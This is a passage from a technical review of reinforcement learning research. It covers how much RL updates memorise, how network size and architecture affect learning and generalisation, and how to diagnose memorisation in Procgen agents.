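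Tan and colleagues then trained the same kind of adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either supervised or reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 95% with both methods. To separate memorisation from skill, they measured how much better the adapter predicted its training answers than new ones, and subtracted the corresponding difference for adapters trained on other additions.

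By this measure, supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. The three-to-one ratio is approximate because there were only three runs of each kind. Both amounts are tiny for an adapter that can hold over 4 million bits.

The difference was much larger for facts the model could not have guessed. In another task, most questions contained their answers, but the researchers planted some "secrets", such as a user's random two-digit code, that the model could produce only from memory. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% in the eight-digit ones, while reinforcement learning stored none of either.

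The model had little chance to learn the secrets, because it earned a reward for a secret only if it happened to produce it. For each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 guesses, and at most 10 were right. It never guessed an eight-digit secret correctly.

With the additions, by contrast, the model often produced the right answer, and each reward then reinforced the whole answer. The one-bit limit applies to what an update reveals about the reward rule, but an update can also store the model's own random choices, which may amount to many more bits. Models in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments similarly memorised their own false statements, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Reinforcement learning is therefore unlikely to store arbitrary facts that a model rarely produces, but it can store what the model produces often.

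### Why a full update looks larger than it needs to be

Full training can produce a change that is hard to compress, even when the useful information is this small. Guo, Zhou and colleagues found this in a robotics study from November 2026, *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They took pretrained robot policies, which take in camera images and a written instruction, and trained them on two sets of simulated tasks. The table shows the best success rate during training.

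| Training | MetaWorld, 50 tasks | LIBERO, 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the demonstrations | 50.0% | 80.1% |
| All weights | 74.0% | 96.0% |
| Rank-64 adapter, default learning rate | 63.2% | 92.1% |
| Rank-4 adapter, controlled step size | 76.0% | 96.4% |

The rank-4 adapter matched full training with less than 0.5% as many trainable parameters. The rank-64 adapter did worse despite having 16 times as many parameters as the rank-4 one. Guo and colleagues attribute this mainly to updates that changed the policy too much at once. When they matched the size of these changes on MetaWorld, adapters of rank 1, 4 and 64 had almost the same average success rate late in training.

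On the LIBERO tasks, compressing the full update after training to the 64 strongest directions in each layer lowered success from 94.1% to 87.0%, losing about half of the gain from reinforcement learning. Yet a rank-4 adapter trained from the start did as well as full training, with weight changes that bore almost no resemblance to the full update. Compressing a finished update is therefore a poor way to measure how much capacity a task needs.

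Much of the full update is probably noise. Over $T$ updates, a consistent signal grows in proportion to $T$, while random noise grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. After 100 updates, the signal is 100 times as large and the noise only 10 times, but the noise remains, spread across many directions. In one test, the change from a single update had a correlation of about 0.25 with the advantages it was trained on. An update trained on randomly shuffled advantages fitted those equally well, and on new episodes the correlation was about zero. Each update mostly fits noise in its own batch, and the useful part emerges only over many updates.

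Training can even collapse when an adapter has spare capacity. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. It scored 79% with a rank-1 adapter and 73% at rank 64, but under 5% at ranks 128 and 256. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse when they chose the best learning rate for each rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, number of updates and learning-rate schedule, so their result is about training stability and does not show that large adapters always fail.

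### Agents that start from scratch

These experiments all started from networks that could already do much of the task. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four language models before and after reinforcement learning. The top-ranked next token changed at only about 1–4% of positions, and the new one was almost always among the original model's top five. A rank-32 adapter trained on 100 problems to imitate the improved model matched its accuracy.

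Akgül and colleagues also replaced the original model's choice with the improved model's wherever the two differed, and recovered the full gain in accuracy. This was bound to happen, because without randomness in the output the procedure reproduces the improved model's text. The small number of differences is more informative.

The starting model matters a great deal. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, a Llama model of the same size reached at most 2.7% with an ordinary adapter, compared with 79% for Qwen.

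Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in a much smaller network. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and move an object, then used adapters to teach it six other tasks. A rank-1 adapter, with 4,082 parameters instead of 675,609, was enough for four of them, while the two harder ones needed a rank of about 2 to 8. The adapters worked less well when the original policy had not learned to use the gripper. Even this arm did not have to learn to locate objects in images, because it received their positions as numbers.

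An agent that learns a game from pixels with random starting weights has to learn everything, including how to recognise a pit or a coin. The small-adapter results are weak evidence of how much capacity this takes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reward provides enough information to make the small change a pretrained model needs to reach a better policy, but too little to teach a network something like language from scratch. A shortage of information may also help explain why, in the Procgen experiments described earlier, actors trained by policy gradient alone often made no progress until they received a second training signal.

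The shortage matters less as training goes on, because the bits add up. As an illustration, suppose an agent memorises a list of 100 actions for each of 200 levels, with 15 possible actions at each step, as in Procgen. The lists take

$$200 \times 100 \times \log_2 15 \approx 78{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

The 622,000-parameter IMPALA network described earlier could store about 1.24 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The lists would take up about 6% of that, and the network could memorise about 3,200 levels before it was full. This estimate leaves out the capacity needed to recognise each level and moment, and nobody has measured the 2-bit figure on game-playing agents.

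Learning these lists from pass-or-fail rewards alone would take at least 78,000 episodes if only one list worked on each level. The CoinRun agents played about 2 million episodes. Most levels can also be solved in many ways, which makes them easier to memorise. If one random list in 1,000 succeeds, identifying one that works takes only about 10 bits per level, or 2,000 bits for all 200 levels. An agent can therefore memorise its training levels even when the reward is sparse, as long as it sometimes succeeds.

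## What larger, sparser and differently built networks do

The previous section ended with an estimate that an ordinary IMPALA network could memorise thousands of Procgen levels, more than most experiments use. A larger network is therefore unlikely to help an agent just because it can memorise more. It can still change how well the agent learns its training task, how well it plays new levels, and how stable training is, but these do not always improve together. Much of the research on network size trains and tests agents on the same task, so it does not measure how well they play new levels.

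### Wider networks on Procgen

When Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen in 2019, they compared the three-layer network from early Atari work, the IMPALA network, and two wider versions of IMPALA with two and four times as many channels in every layer. Multiplying the channels by k multiplies the number of weights by about k², so the widest version had roughly 16 times as many weights as the original IMPALA network. They divided the learning rate by √k for the wider networks and kept all other settings the same.

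Each network trained on every game once with 500 levels and once with unlimited levels. The larger IMPALA networks did significantly better in both cases, although the improvement was much greater in some games than in others. The three-layer network almost completely failed to learn. Its size is unlikely to be the reason, since at this image size it has nearly as many weights as the ordinary IMPALA network.

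An agent trained on unlimited levels gains almost nothing by memorising them, so the larger networks' advantage in that setting must come from learning the games faster. Faster learning may also explain part of their advantage on new levels after training on 500 levels. The experiment shows that a network can have 16 times as many weights without generalising worse, but it does not show that increasing a network's size makes it memorise less.

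### Widths at which returns drop

Other early results were mixed. *In Support of Over-Parametrization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* widened the policy and value networks on four control tasks and found some support for the idea that wider networks perform better. *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that simply enlarging the network did not improve performance, and cited earlier work that mostly attributes this to unstable training. Settings that suit a small network may not suit a large one, and the first study left tuning them for each width to future work.

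In the Purdue University master's thesis *Increasing Policy Network Size Does not Guarantee Better Performance*, Berg looked for exceptions to the rule that larger policy networks do better. Returns mostly rose with width or stayed close to the best. Around certain widths, however, returns fell on both training and test levels, and test returns varied most from run to run. In another case, returns rose with width up to a point and then declined.

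Berg suggests a link with *double descent*, a pattern in supervised learning. As a network grows, its error on new data falls, then rises around the size at which it can only just fit the training data, then falls again. Berg notes that the match is not exact, because in ordinary double descent the network still fits its training data well at the peak, whereas these agents also did worse in training. An agent that had memorised its levels would have kept a high training return, so the drop looks more like some runs failing to learn.

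### Testing value estimates on unseen transitions

*Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examines value estimates, because returns alone do not show why a network has failed to learn. It studies soft actor-critic (SAC), which keeps its past experience in a *replay buffer* and trains on it repeatedly. Beyond some point, more updates per step of play make the agent perform worse, even though they should extract more from the same experience.

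Their main measure is *validation TD error*. The researchers set aside some of the recorded transitions and never train on them. They then compute the usual squared TD error on these transitions:

$$\left(r + \gamma \bar{Q}(s', a') - Q_\theta(s, a)\right)^2$$

$\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the network, used to compute the targets, and $a'$ is an action the current policy would choose. If the error is low on the training transitions but high on the others, the network has fitted the training transitions but does not generalise even to similar ones.

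To rule out other explanations, Li and colleagues recorded one successful agent's experience and trained new agents on it. In the main task, a simulated fish has to swim to a target. Agents that made more updates still did worse, although they all received the same good data, so poor exploration could not be the whole cause. The decline also remained when they shuffled the recording to remove any drift in the data over time. The critic's tendency to overrate actions that were not in the data explained the decline in some tasks but not in this one. But validation TD error rose with the number of updates.

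They then used each measure to choose among agents that made 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step, and ranked the chosen agent's return from 1 (best) to 4. Choosing at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

| Measure used to choose | Average rank, fish task | Average rank, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Validation TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Bias relative to actual returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
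| Overrating of actions not in the data | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Validation TD error was much the best guide in the fish task, but only slightly better than the others across all seven.

Dropout, weight penalties and periodic resets all lowered the error when agents made many updates, but none worked best everywhere. Li and colleagues therefore trained several agents at once, each with a different remedy, and usually let the one with the lowest validation TD error choose the actions. Over 13 tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best single remedy. It selected agents poorly in one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum.

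The agents had to share one replay buffer for the comparison to be fair. TD error is close to zero for an agent that never finds a reward, so with separate buffers the method would favour the agent that had made the least progress.

Validation TD error is also a poor measure of whether a network has memorised its training levels. The held-out transitions come from the same task as the training data, so a network that relies on the wall colour in the red corridor would predict them well too.

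### Why small networks do badly with large batches

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) used the same measure to study network size in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. They trained critics between 256 and 4,096 units wide on simulated robot tasks, varying the number of updates per step and the *batch size* (the number of stored transitions each update averages over). A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient.

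In a humanoid robot crawling task, wider networks had lower TD error on both training and validation transitions. Larger batches lowered the training error at every width. But in networks 256 or 512 units wide, the validation error stopped falling or rose as the batch grew, a problem Fu and colleagues call *TD-overfitting*. Large networks usually benefited from larger batches, until the batches became too large.

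They argue that the problem is not memorisation, because if it were, larger networks, which can store more, would be expected to suffer more. Their explanation is that a small network has to use the same features for many states, so an update that improves its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Some of those estimates serve as targets. The targets get worse, and the next update moves the network towards them. A large batch makes this worse because it pushes the network more consistently towards the bad targets, while the noise in a small batch partly disrupts that push. The single-weight example in the section on bootstrapping is an extreme case, because every update to state A also raised A's own target.

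To test this explanation, the researchers trained a second critic only to predict the main critic's targets, with no influence on the agent or on those targets. When the main critic was small, the second critic had a high validation error however wide it was. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, even a second critic of 512 units could match its targets quite well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network fitting them.

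Fu and colleagues fitted a rule for the largest useful batch size, where N is the size of the network and σ is the number of updates per step:

$$\tilde{B}(\sigma, N) \approx \frac{a}{\sigma^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + b\,N^{-\beta}}$$

The constants are all positive, so the batch size should grow with the network, up to a limit, and shrink as the number of updates rises. The best batch size is only approximate. Agents with batches up to twice the recommended size needed about 16% more data to reach the same return, and those with batches between a sixteenth and an eighth of the recommended size needed 52% more. A researcher who enlarges a network without changing the batch size may still underestimate what the larger network can do.

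Fu and colleagues see an advantage in a large network's ability to change one estimate without disturbing the others, but Lyle and colleagues associate the same property, a high update rank, with memorisation. Both may be right, since weak interference can stabilise TD learning even if it harms generalisation. These experiments cannot settle whether it does, because they never changed the task.

### Removing weights before training

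A large network can also be easier to train with fewer connections. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* starts from SimBa, a design with residual connections and layer normalisation. Before training, the method removes a fixed share of the weights at random, taking a larger share from larger layers. These weights stay removed, and the rest train as usual.

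On the four hardest tasks in a standard set of simulated control problems, including a running dog and a walking humanoid, dense networks got worse beyond about 17 million weights. Sparse networks, which have some of their weights removed, kept improving as they grew. With 109 million weights before removal, they scored up to 40% higher than dense networks with 109 million weights. Removing 90% of 109 million weights leaves about 11 million, so extra storage cannot explain the improvement. At SimBa's default size of about 4.5 million weights, removing a few helped slightly, but removing most hurt performance.

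The study took several measurements to find out why:

| Measurement | Large dense network | Large sparse network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature rank of the critic | Well below that of the small dense network | Rises as more weights are removed |
| Dormant units in the critic | Increase during training | Stay few |
| Size of the critic's gradients | Collapses late in training | Stays high |
| Effect of resetting the network | Large improvement | None, or slight harm |
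| Gradients for different inputs | More strongly related | More independent |

The resets are the most convincing of these. They restore a network's ability to learn, so the large dense networks had evidently lost some of that ability and the sparse ones had not. The other measurements are correlations, and the last one could reflect either more stable training or more memorisation. The agents played only their training tasks, so the study does not show which effect matters more on new tasks.

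Performance also depends on which weights remain. Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025), in *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained deep Q-networks with one hidden layer on two simplified Atari games. They compared several ways of removing about 91% of the hidden layer's weights. In Space Invaders, the dense network averaged a return of about 50 and the randomly thinned one about 40. A network whose units were connected only to neighbouring squares did worst in both games.

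That last result is surprising, because convolutional networks also connect neighbouring squares and usually do well in such games. They may do well because they share weights across positions, which this network did not. The best sparse network came from training a dense network with a penalty on its weights and then removing the smallest weights. It matched the dense network in both games with about a tenth of the hidden weights.

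Random removal helped in very large networks with several layers but hurt in a small network with a single layer. This is consistent with the idea that it mainly fixes problems that appear in large networks.

### Averaging instead of flattening

The IMPALA network has most of its weights in one place. Its convolutional layers turn a Procgen screen into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where on the screen some feature appears. The network then *flattens* the maps into one long list and connects every entry to each of 256 units. In a version with double the usual channels, there are 64 maps of 8 by 8 squares, so this layer has

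$$64 \times 8 \times 8 \times 256 \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

weights, or 73% of the network's total of 1.44 million.

Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, discovered the importance of this layer by accident, when a programming mistake in another experiment removed nearly all of the layer's weights and the agent still played well. They then replaced the flattening with *global average pooling*, which reduces each map to its average. This turns the 64 maps into 64 numbers, which cuts the layer to about 16,000 weights and the whole network to about 410,000.

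They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game at the easy setting. The largest pooled network they tested scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest flattened one, with 35% fewer weights. When both networks had twice the usual number of channels, the flattened network was only slightly behind on the training levels but clearly behind on new ones, as one would expect if pooling reduced memorisation. However, pooling must also help learning in general, because the pooled network did better on the training levels too at the harder setting, and it was ahead when levels were unlimited.

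One likely reason is that pooling makes position on the screen matter less. When the researchers shifted the characters in the Procgen game BigFish across a still background, the flattened network's action probabilities changed considerably, while the pooled network's were more stable. A flattened network has to learn about each position separately, like the dense networks in the maze experiments, whereas with pooling a fish contributes to the same average wherever it is.

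The average keeps some information about position. Each square of a feature map summarises a large part of the screen, so a feature such as "a bigger fish just ahead" can survive, although its exact location is mostly lost. This suits games where relative position determines what to do. In CoinRun and Ninja, however, the character stays at the centre of the screen, so an obstacle's absolute position tells the agent how far away it is. The flattened network did better in these two games at the easy setting, particularly early on, but it lost this advantage at the harder setting, where it stopped improving on new levels sooner.

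Two other remedies that had helped Q-learning agents did not help here: ReDo, which revives dormant units, and a method that gradually removes small weights during training. Trumpp and colleagues point to the different learning rule and the fairly short training as possible reasons. A method that removes weights at random before training might behave differently, but a gain in one kind of agent may not carry over to another.

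### Sharper images

An agent can also fail on new levels because it cannot see them clearly. Procgen normally shows its games at 64 by 64 pixels, where it can be hard to tell which way a small fish is facing. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rendered the same games at five resolutions, from 48 to 112 pixels across, while keeping the visible part of the level the same.

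Higher-resolution images produce larger feature maps, and if the network flattens these maps, the next layer grows too. With four times the usual channels, that layer grows from 2.1 million weights at 64 pixels to 6.4 million at 112. If the network pools the maps instead, the layer has about 33,000 weights at either resolution.

The table gives scores on new levels of all 16 games after training on 200 levels. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means the best possible.

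| Network | Image size at its best | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened, four times the channels | 80 pixels | 0.527 |
| Pooled, four times the channels | 112 pixels | 0.674 |

The flattened network got worse above 80 pixels, even though the larger images contained more information. The pooled network kept improving, with its generalisation gap narrowing from about 0.3 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112 pixels.

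On the training levels, agents scored about 0.9 with most networks and image sizes, so blurred images did not prevent them from doing well there. Coarse details can be enough to recognise a familiar situation and recall what to do, but on a new level the agent has to make out what is in the image. This may be why the extra detail helped mainly on new levels, and why it helped less when the supply of training levels was unlimited.

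The differences between games only partly fit this account. The largest gains came in Dodgeball and StarPilot, where the agent has to follow small moving objects, and there was little gain in CoinRun, where the important obstacles are already clear at 64 pixels. But on the hard setting, sharper images improved both networks in most games, so the agents were learning to play better as well as relying less on memory.

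Two changes also improved the flattened network without pooling. A fourth block of layers, which shrinks the maps further before flattening, let the network benefit from sharper images. Having fewer units after the flattened maps helped too. Both changes limit the size of the layer that follows the flattened maps. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that this matters more than the wider view that an extra block gives each unit. The main drawback of sharper images is training time, which was about 2.7 times as long at 112 pixels as at 64.

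### Very deep networks

Until recently, most agents that received numbers instead of images had networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers, using residual connections and layer normalisation to keep them stable. Networks of up to 64 layers performed 2 to 5 times better than 4-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, and more than 50 times better on some simulated humanoid tasks. Performance often improved in jumps as networks got deeper. A humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, one with 16 layers walked there, and one with 256 learned to vault over a wall.

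These agents did not use TD learning. In *contrastive reinforcement learning*, the critic receives a state, an action and a batch of possible goals, and has to pick out the goal that the agent went on to reach. Its loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

where f scores how well a goal fits the state and action, and $g_i$ is the goal from the same run. Every run teaches the critic something, whether or not the agent reached the goal it was aiming for. Picking one goal out of 256 can supply up to 8 bits, compared with at most one for a pass-or-fail episode. This may help to explain why such large networks could learn at all. When Wang and colleagues deepened networks that used TD learning on the same tasks, performance stopped improving at four layers or got worse.

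A deeper network might do better because it explores more or because it learns more from the same experience. To separate the two, the researchers had one agent collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent had a deep network, but both did badly when it had a shallow one. Depth helped in both ways, but it could not make up for missing data. In a separate test with fixed recordings, extra depth helped little.

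Most of these gains are on the training tasks, but one experiment tested new combinations of start and goal. A four-legged robot trained in a U-shaped maze on journeys of at most 3 units, then had to make longer ones of up to 6. With a 4-layer network, it managed only the easiest new journey. With 16 layers it did moderately well, and with 64 it sometimes reached the farthest goal. The deeper networks could evidently join short journeys into longer ones. However, the maze was the same, so a network could still have used what it had memorised about the walls.

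### Networks that keep their weights the same size

Normalisation is the other main approach. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, redesigned SimBa so that its weights cannot grow. After every update, their network, SimbaV2, rescales each weight vector w to a length of 1:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - \eta \nabla L}{\lVert w - \eta \nabla L \rVert}$$

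Here η is the learning rate and L the loss. Fixing the length prevents the fall in effective learning rate that growing weights cause.

SimbaV2 rescales its inputs and features in the same way. On its own, this would lose information, because the observations (1, 0) and (2, 0) would both become (1, 0). The network therefore appends a constant to each observation before rescaling it. If the constant is 1, the two observations become (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0.89, 0, 0.45), which remain distinct. SimbaV2 also rescales rewards and predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single value, so that unusually large rewards do not cause unusually large updates.

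SimbaV2 had an average normalised return of 0.848 over 57 simulated control tasks, with one update per environment step. The original SimBa reached 0.818 with its most compute-intensive settings, and BRO, another large residual design, reached 0.807. The improvement is modest, but SimbaV2 used the same settings for every task and did not need resets. The sizes of its weights and gradients stayed steady during training, while SimBa's fluctuated. *Momba* (2026) adapted the design to agents that pursue several objectives at once, leaving out one part of the reward scaling that did not help.

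Lee and colleagues say SimbaV2 scales up without overfitting, by which they mean that its return keeps rising as the network grows or is updated more. The agents were tested on the tasks they had trained on, so this is evidence of stable learning, not of generalisation.

### Why the number of weights predicts so little

These changes affect storage, training and generalisation differently. The first column below is inferred from the number of trainable weights, since none of the studies measured how many random levels the modified networks could fit.

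| Change | Storage capacity | Learning on the training task | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| More channels or units | Higher | Better in some designs, unstable in others | Higher on Procgen |
| Random removal of weights | Lower | Better in very large networks | Not tested |
| Weights of fixed length | About the same | More stable | Not tested |
| More layers | Higher | Much better with contrastive learning, but not with TD learning | Tested only on new journeys in the same maze |
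| Average pooling | Lower | Slightly to clearly better | Higher |
| Sharper images, with pooling | The same | Slightly to clearly better | Higher |

The evidence for favouring transferable features is strongest for pooling. It lowers storage capacity and, at the easy setting, improves scores on new levels more than on familiar ones. A plausible mechanism is that it makes the network depend less on screen position. Sharper images help by showing the agent features it could not otherwise have used. Normalisation and random removal mainly make training easier. They might also improve generalisation, but easier training may equally make the agent better at memorising.

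The number of weights is a poor guide to performance partly because it doesn't reflect how the weights are arranged. In the humanoid task, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 2,048 units, although the second has more than twenty times as many weights.

The parameter count also leaves out the learning rule and the training settings. The same extra layers that greatly improved contrastive agents did not help agents trained by TD learning, and the same large batch that helped a wide critic harmed a narrow one. Two networks of equal size can therefore differ in whether they learn at all.

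## How to tell memorisation from other failures

An agent that does badly on new levels may have memorised its training levels, or it may never have learned the game at all. Training on more levels helps an agent that memorises but does little for one that has yet to find a reward. A few measurements, taken in the right order, can usually tell the two problems apart.

### Start with the random floor

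Diagnosing memorisation starts with measuring the average returns of the agent and of a random policy on both the training levels and the held-out levels. The random policy's returns take minutes to measure.

| Agent on training levels | Agent on held-out levels | Likely explanation | What to look into next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the floor | Near the floor | It has learned little or nothing | Exploration, optimisation, capacity |
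| Well above | Near the floor | It has memorised, or relies on something that fails on new levels | More levels, hidden parts of the image |
| Well above | Above, but clearly lower | Some of what it learned carries over | The same |
| Well above | About the same | Its behaviour works across this generator's levels | Altered levels |

The generalisation gap alone cannot distinguish the first row from the last, because it is small in both.

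Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 others. Each game had six runs, three for each of two network designs. The table gives average returns after 8 million steps. The "blind" column gives the return Cobbe and colleagues published for agents trained with their observations blanked out. Their set-up was different, so this column is only a rough guide.

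| Game | Random, held-out | Blind | Agent, training | Agent, held-out | Held-out, always taking the most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 2.5 | 18.12 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | −1.5 | 24.10 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 1 | 4.40 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 1.5 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
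| BossFight | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 3.5 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

StarPilot and CoinRun both have a gap close to zero. In StarPilot the agents scored eleven times the floor on new levels, so they had learned a good deal that carried over. The CoinRun agents also beat random play, but scored only slightly more than a blind agent. Their tiny gap may mean they had mostly learned to run right, which works equally well on every level.

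A large gap can mislead too. If R is the agent's return and F the floor, the gap splits into three parts:

$$\text{gap} = (R_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{train}}) - (R_{\text{held-out}} - F_{\text{held-out}}) + (F_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{held-out}})$$

For Heist, the gap is 0.88 + 0.27 + 0.39 = 1.54. A quarter of it (0.39) also appears with random play, either because the training levels are slightly easier or by chance. The agents' gain of 0.88 on their training levels was not statistically significant after Keshari corrected for testing eight games.

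Keshari trained agents on three of the games for 25 million steps, and the gap grew in all of them:

| Game | Training return, 8M and 25M steps | Held-out return, 8M and 25M steps | Gap, 8M and 25M steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.1, 30.0 | 18.4, 27.9 | −0.2, 2.1 |
| FruitBot | 24.1, 26.9 | 22.9, 21.0 | 1.2, 5.9 |
| Heist | 4.4, 6.9 | 2.9, 3.0 | 1.5, 3.9 |

In StarPilot, longer training made the agents much better at new levels, despite the wider gap. In FruitBot, it made them slightly worse, though still far better than chance. In Heist, only the training return rose above chance, so Heist is the clearest case of memorisation of the three. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16 and made fewer, larger updates, so training length may not explain all of these changes.

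These agents were not well trained by Procgen standards. Most had about a third of the usual 25 million steps, and Keshari omitted the standard reward rescaling. On a scale where a blind agent scores 0 and the best possible score is 1, they averaged 0.19 on held-out levels. The results therefore describe experiments with little training. Heist is probably an exception, because the held-out return there also ended close to that of a random agent in Cobbe and colleagues' results.

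Random play is the lowest sensible baseline, and a simple fixed policy can be a much stricter one. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), agents came to a fork that looked the same in two versions of the environment, but the correct arm depended on which version they were in. Always taking the same arm would succeed half the time. A Q-learning agent without memory succeeded only about 19% of the time, because the two versions kept pulling its estimates in opposite directions and it often wavered at the fork.

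The floor also depends on how success is scored. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a set of robot tasks designed to test memory, tested uniformly random actions. They succeeded once when reaching the goal at any moment counted as success, and never when the robot had to be at the goal at the end of the episode. The paper also warns that beating random actions does not show that a robot remembers anything, since a skilled robot with no memory would beat them too.

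### Check which policy the score describes

During testing, an agent can either sample actions from its policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled. The same networks scored 0.60, about half the random-play score of 1.17, when they always took the most probable action. A researcher who tested them only the second way would conclude that they had learned nothing useful.

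One likely reason is that an agent without randomness can get stuck. Suppose its policy gives a 51% probability to moving right on one square and a 51% probability to moving left on the square to its right. If the agent always takes the more probable action, it moves back and forth between the two squares forever, while an agent that samples its actions soon leaves them.

Another possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing in a given game. If three equivalent actions for "left" have a probability of 0.2 each and "down" has 0.4, the policy moves left with a probability of 0.6, but its most probable single action is down. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The choice changed on 38% of steps in Miner, but the return did not improve. This favours the first explanation but does not prove it, because the test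 did not combine actions that are equivalent only in certain situations.

Sampling does not always give the higher return. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action did better in all six runs. Either rule can be legitimate, as long as the training and held-out scores both use it. A Q-learning agent has little need to choose between them, because its policy is to take the highest-valued action.

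Keshari also examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions for their policy-gradient agents. In nine of them, the test code inherited this rule for choosing actions rather than setting it explicitly. Six reported a running average of test episodes collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. Readers may therefore not know which policy the published numbers describe, although this does not make the numbers wrong.

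*Policy entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, is a poor substitute for these comparisons. A high value doesn't always mean that the agent is undecided. An agent that is certain it should go left, but spreads its probability evenly over three equivalent actions for "left", has an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when the maximum with 15 actions is ln 15 ≈ 2.71. In Keshari's games, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from choices between equivalent actions. By the entropy thresholds Keshari chose, six of the eight games were doubtful, but in four of those six the agents clearly beat the floor on new levels. PPO's entropy bonus is also designed to keep entropy high.

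### When the training return is low

An agent that scores near the minimum on its own training levels has not successfully memorised them. It may never have found good behaviour, or it may have found it and failed to learn from it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes comparing the best 5% of the episodes an agent has produced with its average episode. If the two are close, the agent needs to explore better. If the best episodes are far above the average, the agent has found good behaviour but cannot repeat it, which suggests a problem with optimisation.

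In Montezuma's Revenge, a deep Q-network's average score was close to zero, although many of its episodes scored much higher. This fits Lyle and colleagues' result that agents in that game could not use the rewards they found. When Berseth added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, returns improved, but the gap between the best and average episodes grew.

Luck can also produce a gap between an agent's best episodes and its average. A random policy completes about 35% of Heist's training levels, and each completion scores 10, so its best 5% of episodes average 10 while its overall average is about 3.5. This gap would suggest a serious optimisation problem, although the policy isn't learning at all. In games with many levels, the best episodes may simply be those on the easiest levels. Researchers should therefore calculate the same gap for random play, or compare episodes on a single level.

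Berseth partly avoids the problem by using small games with no randomness, where replaying the best sequence of actions always earns the same score. The agents still fell short of that score. In one game, however, a deep Q-network came close to its best episodes once it stopped taking occasional random actions, so exploration during play caused some of the shortfall.

The next step is to change one thing at a time:

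| Test | Informative result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same network to copy demonstrations | It plays the training levels well | The network is large enough and its observations are sufficient | Whether trial and error could find this behaviour, and whether it generalises |
| Reward partial progress, but score the agent by the original reward | The original score rises | The reward was too rare or carried too little information | Whether the agent explores better or learns more from the same experience |
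| Train the stalled network and a fresh one on the same new targets | The stalled network has a larger error | Training has reduced its target-fitting capacity | Whether this is why the agent stalled |
| Enlarge the network | The training return rises | Size was part of the problem | Whether the agent needed more storage or was just easier to train |
| Resume training with smaller changes to the policy | The return starts to rise again | The updates were too large for the noise in them | Whether another problem will appear later |

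A network that cannot copy demonstrations may be too small, or its observations may lack something it needs. The agents at the fork had the second problem, which a larger network could not have solved. When they also received their previous observation and action, their success rate rose to 88%. A low feature rank is some evidence that a network has lost capacity to fit targets, but comparing it directly with a fresh network gives better evidence.

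The last test in the table comes from Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*. PPO estimates how to improve the policy from a limited batch of episodes, so every estimate is noisy. Large steps then keep carrying the policy past the best point instead of settling there. The same thing happens when gradient descent minimises x² using a slope with random noise of standard deviation σ. With step size η, the average squared distance from the minimum ends up at

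$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4(1-\eta)}$$

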